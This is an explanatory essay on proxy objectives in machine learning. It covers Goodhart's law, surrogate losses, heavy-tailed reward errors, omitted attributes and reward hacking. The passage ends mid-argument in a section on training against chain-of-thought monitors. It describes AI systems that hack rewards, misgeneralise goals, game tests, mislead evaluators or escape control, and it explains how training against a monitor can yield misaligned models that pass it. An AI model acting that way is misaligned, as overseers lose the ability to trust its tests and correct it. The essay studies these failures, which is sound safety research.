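# Proxy objectives and intermediate properties as substitutes for training goals that cannot be specified

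## What a proxy is, and why the real goal often cannot be trained on

In machine learning, a developer creates a computer program by adjusting numbers instead of writing rules. The developer picks a model, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers (its parameters), gathers examples, and chooses a loss function, which assigns low numbers to good outputs and high numbers to bad ones. Training then changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss on the examples. In the usual notation, h is the model, x is a single example, ℓ(h, x) is the loss on that example, and D is the distribution the examples come from, meaning the possible cases and how often each occurs. The aim is a low expected loss, E[ℓ(h, x)] for x drawn from D, but training has only a sample from D.

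*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that most of what developers do to a modern language model fits this description. In pre-training, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers developers supplied. In reinforcement learning, where the model tries things and receives a numerical reward, the loss is the negative of the expected reward.

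Generalisation is how well behaviour learned on training data carries over to new cases. Learning theory provides guarantees for the easier version, in which the new cases come from the same distribution D as the training data. These guarantees no longer hold under distribution shift, when the kinds of cases met in use differ from those seen in training.

Even a model that generalises perfectly in this sense may not do what anybody wanted. The real goal is whatever the developers want from the system, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that training or testing uses in its place. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that choosing a proxy means choosing both a loss function and data, and either choice can be wrong. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the standard example of image classification. The developer wants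 a model that classifies any image correctly, but the loss function counts only errors on one particular set of labelled images. Similarly, predicting the next word is a proxy for responding sensibly to any text. Both proxies were good enough to be very useful. Rudner and Toner suggest that this is not a coincidence, because many of the tasks where machine learning had progressed fastest were those where a good-enough proxy was easy to find.

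### What proxies measure

Most proxies measure results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines the pure form, a reward that depends only on the outcome. A test suite for AI-written code is an everyday example, since it checks what the code does and not how the model wrote it.

Other proxies measure the model's internals. To measure flatness, for instance, a researcher changes the parameters slightly and records how much the training loss rises. A small rise means the model is in a flat region of the loss, and many researchers have expected such models to generalise better. A grader can also score a language model's reasoning by marking each step the model writes before its answer as valid or invalid, regardless of the final answer.

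Flatness and valid steps are both intermediate properties. These are proxies that describe the model or its reasoning rather than its results, and developers pursue them because they expect them to lead to the real goal. Using an intermediate property therefore requires one more assumption than using a measure of results. The measurement has to be accurate, and the property also has to bring about the real goal.

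The categories are not sharply separated. Honesty, for example, is a trait of the model, but testers usually have to infer it from the model's answers. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a similar line in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He distinguishes "behavioral science", which studies an AI system from the outside, from "transparency tools", which give some access to its internal processes, and he expects the best methods to combine the two.

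### Three obstacles to training on the real goal

The most obvious obstacle is that the real goal concerns cases nobody has seen. A spam filter has to work on next year's mail, which does not exist yet. Collecting more of the available data does not always help. Carlsmith mentions tasks that take many months to complete, for which a developer can collect a few examples but not the thousands needed for training. Carlsmith also mentions situations that nobody can yet produce, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. Rudner and Toner add consequences that only become visible over long periods or when a system runs at large scale. In all these cases, the developers may know exactly what they want but lack the data to train for it.

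Some goals also cannot be stated exactly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a mismatch is "inevitable" because a learning algorithm needs an explicit mathematical function, while the developer's intent is implicit and the function can at best correlate with it. This is too strong as a universal claim. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point to an exception in mathematics: if the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker judges the result, passing the check is the same as achieving the goal. But few goals are like that. In an example from Rudner and Toner, even "move the mug" has unstated conditions (within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else), and the designer's formula rewards keeping a distance from objects and penalises slowness and misplacement. They distinguish three specifications that can all differ: the ideal specification (what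 the designer actually wants), the design specification (the formula), and the revealed specification (what the robot does in use).

Developers commonly avoid having to write the goal down by asking people to judge outputs and training a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The reward model's scores are still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists them, along with labels from other AI systems and automatic checks, as the materials from which developers build rewards, and describes such a reward as misspecified when it fails to rank outputs in the order the true objective would. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) warns that even with a single person whose preferences are fixed and well defined, subtle misspecifications can give unacceptable results when a system rigidly optimises the literal specification.

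Driving shows how a sensible proxy can rank a worse model above a better one. The goal, in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's words, is to "drive safely and comfortably", and nobody knows how to express that fully as a loss function. A natural substitute is imitation, where the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the path a human driver took. This rewards the model for copying bad habits, such as rolling slowly through stop signs, which many people do. A less obvious flaw is that the loss is averaged over scenes. On a wide road, a driver may safely keep a little to the left or right, and the model incurs a small penalty in scene after scene unless it predicts these paths in the right proportions. Hazards are so rare that even a terrible prediction in one barely changes the average.

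Suppose a test set has 10,000 driving scenes, 10 of which contain hazards, and two models score as follows.

| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per ordinary scene (9,990 scenes) | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Loss per hazard (10 scenes) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Average over all 10,000 scenes | 0.102 | 0.110 |

Model A has the better average but is ten times worse on hazards. The hazards add only 0.002 to its average, while it gains 0.01 on ordinary roads. The average would favour model B only if hazards were more than five times as common, at 56 in 10,000. More data in the same proportions or a better training algorithm would not change the ranking, because the problem is not in the sampling or the optimisation. The system scores well on the proxy but misses the real goal. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, practitioners deal with this by designing several proxies by hand, such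 as one for stop signs and another for wide roads. Their theory, Aligned-PAC learning, builds on this practice by giving each requirement its own data and pass mark.

The remaining obstacle is that testing for the real goal can be dangerous. Carlsmith considers AI systems capable enough that some situations would give them a real chance of escaping human control. Developers want such a system not to take that chance, but testing this directly would mean offering it the chance, and if the system took it, they might be unable to correct the mistake. So they have to train and test on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Behaviour on safe inputs is the proxy. The developers may be able to state the real goal clearly but still have no way to measure it.

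He does not think that this alone makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance, and engineers got the moon landing right on the first attempt that mattered. A system also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every conceivable one. A first success would also be evidence for the method, although each later step to new kinds of dangerous input again has to be taken without testing it first.

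He worries about complications that are mostly absent from the cases of Bob and the moon landing. Even on safe inputs, evaluators may be unable to tell good behaviour from bad, for example when a system's work is too complicated for them to follow. Training may then reward lies or cheating that they failed to notice. Even when they recognise bad behaviour, they may fail to train it away. Useful data may be scarce, and fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable, because a system that is good enough at hacking or manipulation is dangerous in more situations. The system may also behave well in tests to mislead the people running them, and its internal processes are hard to interpret.

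Carlsmith says it is an open question which flaws in training lead to which dangers, because a system that has learned to cheat on its tasks would not necessarily try to take over the world. He also notes that developers can test an AI system quickly and cheaply on an enormous range of safe inputs, then change one thing in its training and test it again, which nobody can do with Bob. That makes the proxy much more informative than ordinary acquaintance with a person. How much this helps depends heavily on whether the system is gaming the tests, since a system that games them can pass a great many.

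### A faulty measure, or the wrong lesson from a correct one

Training on a proxy can fail in two basic ways. In one, the measure leaves out part of the real goal. Sometimes a system exploits the omission. Rudner and Toner describe a boat in a racing video game that earned the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finishing the race. Earning a high reward by means that defeat its purpose is called reward hacking. A system can also fail simply by optimising an incomplete measure, without exploiting it. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had already hired, so that "similar to past hires" stood in for "strong candidate". The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the same point about code that passes every supplied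 test but has a bug on an input nobody tested.

Such cases illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first referred to it in a paper on British monetary policy for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia. In his original version, a pattern that economists have found in the data will "tend to collapse" when policymakers rely on it to control the economy. The Bank of England's *Setting monetary objectives* describes the money supply as an "intermediate target" in a strategy against inflation, and an intermediate property plays much the same role in training. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later distinguished several mechanisms that the law covers.

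The other basic failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when there is no gap in the reward. The measure is right on the training data, but the system learns a different goal that fits those data equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains that two settings of a model's parameters may both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Since the training score doesn't separate them, which one the system ends up with depends on the model's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as the random values from which training started.

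The main example from Shah and colleagues is an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a bot that knew the order accompanied the agent, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but kept following the bot, even though it lost reward by doing so and could observe the loss. When they instead turned its visual input upside down, it just got stuck. Shah and colleagues count this as an ordinary failure of generalisation and a less harmful one, because an agent that does nothing scores about zero, while one that competently follows the wrong guide scores well below zero. Their definition therefore requires that the system still has the capabilities the intended goal needs and that its behaviour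 fits some other goal, without assuming anything about what the system wants.

The same thing can happen without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which it asked a user for the values of two unknown variables and then computed an expression. When the expression was "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?" before answering. All ten examples were equally consistent with always asking at least one question and with asking only when necessary.

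*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur together, when a system is given an imperfect goal and also generalises it badly. Which failure has occurred can also depend on what counts as the proxy. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster, while shields protected it but earned nothing. Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not. If the proxy is the reward alone, it was correct throughout and the agent learned the wrong goal. But if the proxy includes the training data, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose, then it was incomplete because the episodes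 were too short. Either way, the remedy was more varied training, not a change to the reward. More data of the same kind would not have fixed Amazon's tool, because more résumés from past hires would have taught it the same preference more precisely.

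## What mathematics says about optimising a proxy

For some proxies, including one of the most common loss functions in machine learning, there is a proof that improving the proxy also improves the real goal under certain conditions.

### A proxy with a guarantee

A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into spam (+1) and other mail (−1). For each email x, a model computes a score f(x), and the sign of the score is the filter's answer. The natural loss is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Training on this loss directly is hard because a small change to the parameters usually leaves every answer the same. The loss then doesn't change either, so it can't be used to tell which direction to move the parameters.

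Developers therefore train on a substitute, called a surrogate loss. One example is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the model's score. The loss is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and it rises steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least 1. The hinge loss is also convex, meaning its graph never curves downwards, so for simple models training cannot get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point.

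On noisy data even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, so what matters is the excess: how much worse a model does than the best possible one. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, proved general bounds that link the excess error rate to the excess surrogate loss. For the hinge loss the bound is especially simple:

excess error rate ≤ excess average hinge loss

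To see why, suppose 80% of emails with a certain wording are spam. Answering "spam" is wrong 20% of the time and answering "not spam" is wrong 80% of the time, so the excess error of "not spam" is 0.6. For a score a between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is 0.8(1 − a) + 0.2(1 + a) = 1 − 0.6a, which is lowest at a = 1, where it equals 0.4. A negative score, which means "not spam", gives a loss of at least 1, so its excess hinge loss is at least 0.6. The same calculation works for any percentage, and averaging over all kinds of email gives the inequality.

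A surrogate is "classification-calibrated" if minimising it leads to the more probable answer for every input. Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex surrogate has this property exactly when it has a negative derivative where y·f(x) is zero. Calibrated surrogates still differ in how tightly they bound the error rate. With the hinge loss, an excess loss of 0.02 means an excess error rate of at most 0.02. With the exponential loss, e^(−y·f(x)), the same excess loss allows an excess error rate of almost 0.2, because the bound involves a square root.

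Both sides of the inequality are averages over the same distribution of cases, so a low hinge loss guarantees nothing if the distribution changes. The excess is also measured against the best of all possible classifiers, so it can become small only if the model is flexible enough to come close to that classifier.

As an example of an inflexible model, suppose a model can only multiply one feature x by a number w. All the emails are spam, 90% of them have x = 1, and the other 10% have x = −20. With w = 1, the model is wrong on 10% of emails, but its average hinge loss is 2.1 because those few errors are so large. With w = −0.05, it is wrong on 90% of emails, but its average hinge loss is 0.945, the lowest this model can reach. Training on hinge loss would therefore produce the much worse classifier. The inequality still holds, since 0.9 is less than 0.945, but it only guarantees an error rate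 of at most 94.5%, which is too weak to be useful.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Most proxies have no such inequality. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can weaken its connection to the goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If a company hires the applicants with the best interview scores, they will on average be somewhat worse than their scores suggested. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. Wind gauges may read too low above the speeds they can handle, so the usual relation between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds in the worst storms.

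In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes its relation to the goal. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build a windmill, but many windmills in one place slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own aims. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

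Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also the mildest effect, at least when the noise is well-behaved.

### When the error has heavy tails

Suppose the goal values of the available options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same distribution. The best estimate of an option's goal value is then its proxy score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance, which is one half. A proxy score of 4 predicts a goal value of 2, and a score of 6 predicts 3. High scores overstate the goal value on average, but a higher score still predicts a better option. More noise reduces the gain without reversing it. If the variance of the error is 9 instead of 1, a score of 4 predicts a goal value of 0.4.

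John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* starts from the observation that if a proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, optimising the proxy harder still improves the goal on average under a wide variety of assumptions. Getting a worse result than no optimisation requires assuming considerably more.

But the gain can disappear if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. The table compares normally distributed error with error from a standard heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance).

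| Proxy score | Expected goal value with normal error | Expected goal value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

If the error is normally distributed, a proxy score of 20 most likely comes from the goal and the error contributing about 10 each. If the error is heavy-tailed, by far the most likely explanation is one very large error, in an option whose goal value is ordinary. Beyond some point, stricter selection therefore loses the gain, and the expected goal value returns to 0, the average over all options, but doesn't fall below it.

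*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a common safeguard prevents this. When developers train a language model on the scores of a reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is the sum over all outputs x of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)), where Q is the starting model's distribution and P is the new model's. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and large if the new model often produces outputs that the starting model almost never did. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the starting model will keep producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately.

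Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed rewards a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Their construction makes a few outputs with extreme rewards more probable and barely changes the probabilities of the rest. Suppose the starting model exceeds a reward of t with probability 1/t³, so that it exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. Raising this to once in a thousand adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Raising the probability of exceeding a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The construction doesn't work with light tails. If the probability of exceeding t is e^(−t), a gain of about 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10, however high the threshold.

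If the true usefulness of outputs is light-tailed, a new model with a very small KL divergence from the old one stays about as useful. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case where the new model has an enormous reward but is no more useful than the old one. The name is misleading, because in their theorem training doesn't make the model less useful. They also proved that if usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the best model's expected usefulness grow without limit.

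The unfavourable theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think other outcomes are more likely under the ordinary penalty. Capping the reward also rules the problem out, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

They also tested two openly available reward models and found mostly light tails. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 outputs from a chat model. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing that would help a model exploit the reward model at a low KL divergence. If a model produced the best text from the search 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible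 texts, so it can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that stronger selection raises the goal value without limit if the errors depend on the goal value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal value is standard normal, and the proxy has large normal errors for middling options (goal values between −1 and 1) and no errors for the rest. The proxy is unbiased at every goal value, but almost all the highest scores come from middling options with large positive errors. As selection strengthens, the goal value therefore approaches a low limit. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because the better middling options need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why experimenters have measured declining quality in models trained on reward models with apparently light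 tails.

### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also be wrong more systematically, by omitting things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, the world has several attributes, and more of each is better, but limited resources keep them from all being high at once. The proxy rewards increases in some attributes and ignores the others.

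One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The table adds to this example invented starting values, a minimum of 0 for each attribute, and the assumption that the system reduces diversity and well-being equally.

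| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Best point on the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because there are unused resources and the starting mix is unbalanced. Later it takes resources from attributes the proxy omits, which matter more as they become scarcer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

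This alone does not show that the outcome is bad, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. The paper's main theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness. Roughly, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough. This is typically because every attribute has diminishing returns. If the condition holds, optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or below, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this does not happen.

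Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), argues that compactness is the wrong condition. He finds it too weak because the outcome depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Compactness holds in his example, where the features are happiness x and beauty y, the utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to no beauty and a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3) with a utility of 6, but a small gain for someone who starts at (2, 2). Neth also finds compactness too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely do harm even when utility has such a limit.

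He instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. At the start, some omitted feature must be above its minimum, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. If optimisation settles down, it must then end in a worse state than it started in. The recommender in the table meets this condition because, with no diversity, the best possible total is 17.3, below the initial 18. Actual Balance is more useful than compactness because it concerns the actual situation, and a developer could at least try to judge whether it holds. However, it comes close to assuming the conclusion, which follows almost immediately once we know that the omitted features end at their minimum and that this is worse than the starting state.

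Wentworth also argues that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on the starting point. He considers a Soviet nail factory whose managers are judged by the number of nails, so they make huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If the factory started with a random mould, which might well be far too big, making it smaller would give more nails and better ones. Optimising the proxy does harm only when the proxy trades off against something else of value. Wentworth expects such trade-offs to be common in practice because people have usually already made the improvements that made nothing else worse. The factory is then at a Pareto optimum, where any further improvement in one thing makes another worse. Even there, pursuing the proxy may help for a while, for example if the factory had been making too few nails out of perfectionism.

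A reader of the essay gave an even simpler example. Someone wants to maximise x + y within a circle, x² + y² ≤ 2, but can only measure x. Inside the circle, increasing x always helps. At the edge, increasing x means reducing y, and the total falls from 2 at the best point, (1, 1), to 1.41 at the point with the highest x.

Together, these arguments make it plausible that an incomplete proxy will cause harm when a system that has already been tuned goes on to optimise it very hard. It is unclear how much optimisation this takes, because the theorems describe where optimisation ends, not how soon it becomes harmful.

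Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two solutions. A system that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged can pursue its proxy safely. Alternatively, people can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This gives steady improvement if the system wastes no resources and works slowly enough for people to keep up. Neth objects that people would have to know how much each attribute currently contributes to true utility, and they used a proxy because they couldn't measure this. He prefers the more modest approach of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This only requires people to know whether things are getting better or worse, though even that can be hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has other possible causes.

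### Rewards as directions

A proxy reward can include every part of the real goal and still differ from it, for instance by giving the parts the wrong weights. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimise, whatever the kind of difference. They call two rewards "hackable" if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that the rewards rank in opposite orders. With an unhackable proxy, a change of policy that increases the expected proxy reward can never decrease the expected true reward.

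They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or does not, but hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true objective. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with a probability of 90% scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true objective, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

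Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policies include every way of choosing actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small step increases one and decreases the other, and that step is possible from any policy that sometimes takes every action.

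Restricting attention to policies that do well on the proxy doesn't avoid this result, but restricting it to a finite set of policies does, because some useful unhackable pair of reward functions then always exists. The result shows only that a harmful change exists, even if training would never make it, and the harm may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

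Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues used the same geometry to study limited optimisation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The possible frequencies form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. Inside it, training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy moves in a straight line in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the path reaches a face, it must turn to follow the face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

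Suppose someone wants to go north (the true goal) but has a compass that points north-east (the proxy). Following the compass takes them north as well as east until they reach a fence that runs from west-north-west to east-south-east. They can then get further north-east only by following the fence east-south-east, which takes them south. With a different fence, they might have continued north. Each new fence forces another turn and brings another risk of moving away from the goal, and the turns become less favourable as optimisation continues.

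A developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ should therefore stop training once the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. Until then, the direction of movement is within 90° − θ of the proxy, and so within 90° of every true reward the developer considers possible, which means that none of these rewards can be falling. In the example, θ is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. Following the fence gives only 0.38 of the full rate, so the walker should stop at the fence.

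Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small simulated worlds such as grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with proxies made by blending two random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, but that figure depends on how they generated the rewards and can't be applied to language models. The stopping rule prevented every such fall. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it guards against every possible true reward when only one is real. The rule needs a correct upper limit on the angle, which can't be found without some independent knowledge of the true reward.

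A small error in the reward can also cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a final goal that brings a large reward M and an instrumental goal that is useful only for reaching it. After reaching the final goal, the agent spends a very long time in an ordinary state, so its average reward is low. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the instrumental goal, staying there earns a higher average (M/20 in the example), so the best policy under the proxy never goes on to the final goal.

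### Falling short of the stated objective

All these theorems assume that training increases the proxy, and the strongest ones assume that it does so without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously*, published in October 2025, argues that training never fully achieves even the objective that developers give it. The gap between the trained model and the ideal one is the sum of three errors. The model may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error), the data are a finite sample (estimation error), and training stops before it finds the exact minimum (optimisation error).

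The paper treats each of these errors as zero or greater, but the last one can be negative. A model whose training stopped early can do better on new cases than the exact minimiser of the training loss, and developers often stop early for this reason. The total still can't be negative, and in practice it is almost never zero.

The paper cites theorems for particular families of distributions in which the effect of optimisation depends on the gap between proxy and goal. Optimisation remains useful if the gap has a lighter tail than the goal, but if the tail is heavier, further optimisation can become useless or lower the goal's value, in some cases without limit. Since nobody can measure the gap for a general-purpose AI system, the paper considers the harmful case a plausible default and calls for a limit on optimisation.

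The first half of the argument doesn't support this very well, because falling short of an objective is often harmless. With the hinge loss, for example, a model whose loss is 0.02 above the lowest possible has an error rate at most 0.02 above the lowest possible. Falling short can even protect against a bad proxy, which is how early stopping works. The second half is more serious, because developers do not know how heavy the tails are. But that doesn't show that the tails are heavy, and the few measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest they are not.

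### Which assumptions make the difference

The hinge guarantee covers every classifier that training could find, whereas a correlation between proxy and goal covers only the cases in which someone observed it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this difference to define reward hacking, which occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward below its level under that policy. Without a guarantee for all cases, the result of optimising a proxy depends largely on how the proxy's error is distributed and whether it is related to the goal. If the error is independent of the goal and has light tails, optimisation is worthwhile at any strength. Heavy tails can remove the gain, and an error that depends on the goal can limit it even when the tails are light.

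Optimisation makes the goal worse outright only when the two also conflict, so that the proxy can rise only if the goal falls. This conflict may come from limited resources or from limits on what is possible, and it matters most when optimisation continues after the easy improvements are gone. The amount of optimisation is therefore as important as the quality of the proxy, since the same recommender is better than its starting point halfway through optimisation and worse than it at the end.

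The papers also define failure differently. For Skalse and colleagues, a proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. Karwowski and colleagues count any fall from peak performance, even if the system still does better than at the start. In the main theorem of Kwa and colleagues, the system ends up doing as well as it did at the start, and only the results on omitted features predict that it will do worse. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that much of the theory does not distinguish disappointing results from disastrous ones, and propose two reference points. The baseline value is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, as if all the benefits of past and future human effort were gone. They measure a catastrophe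 by how far the outcome falls from the baseline value towards the orthogonal value. In a small grid world where they could calculate both, the baseline value was 7.8 and the orthogonal value was 0, so a system that achieved 7 would do slight harm and one that achieved 1 would destroy most of what people had built up.

Developers can check some of these assumptions more easily than others. They can make a model more flexible, collect data from the setting where they will use it, and limit how much training changes it. They can learn how the errors are distributed, or how large the angle between the proxy and the true reward is, only if they can measure the real goal in at least some cases.

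## Training on a proxy compared with testing on it

The theorems about optimisation apply when training pushes a proxy upwards. Developers can also keep a proxy out of training and use it only to test the finished model. The proxy still has the same flaws, but training has not optimised the model to exploit them.

### Discarding failures or penalising them

In March 2025, the researcher Matt MacDermott published an example that puts numbers on the difference. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) retells it as part of a longer argument about proxies in training. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer.)

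A developer has a list of training ideas, and only one in ten produces an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers want. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because for any misaligned model that fails, a small change to its parameters would give another misaligned model that passes.

Suppose the developer uses the test only after training. If a model fails, the developer throws it away and trains a new one with another random idea from the list, until one passes. Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. The developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get a model that passes.

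Now suppose the developer instead adds a term to the loss function that penalizes failing the test. Training then changes the parameters until the model passes, but the smallest change that makes a misaligned model pass may leave it misaligned. If this happens every time, all 1,000 models pass and 100 of them are aligned. The chance that a passing model is aligned is still 10%, so the developer learns nothing from a pass.

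The 50% follows from Bayes' rule if each new model is an independent draw from the same list and the test's error rates are correct for models from that list. The 10% is based on an intuition about which models training would produce, which MacDermott says is not quite a mathematical question. Even if a nearby misaligned model passes, training might not find it. For example, if the penalty made all the aligned models pass but only half of the misaligned ones, the chance that a passing model is aligned would be 18%.

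MacDermott illustrates the idea with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops passers-by and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize. The first person to claim his money may well have looked up the translation.

Real developers are somewhere between Alice and Bob. They use the scores of earlier models to decide what to try next, rather than picking ideas at random until a model passes, and they usually want the highest score they can get. This puts some optimisation pressure on the test. MacDermott expects this pressure to do much less harm than a penalty would, because developers in ordinary machine learning routinely use held-out data to choose between models and overfit to it only mildly.

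A held-out test also can't make up for very bad odds. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several tests can help a lot if their errors are independent. With two independent tests as accurate as the one in the original example, 81 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones would pass both, so a model that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned.

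### When training on the proxy wins

A reply to MacDermott points out that the argument compares only how informative the test is, while training on the test can also change how many models are aligned in the first place. Bayes' rule in odds form keeps the two effects apart:

odds of alignment after passing = base odds × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

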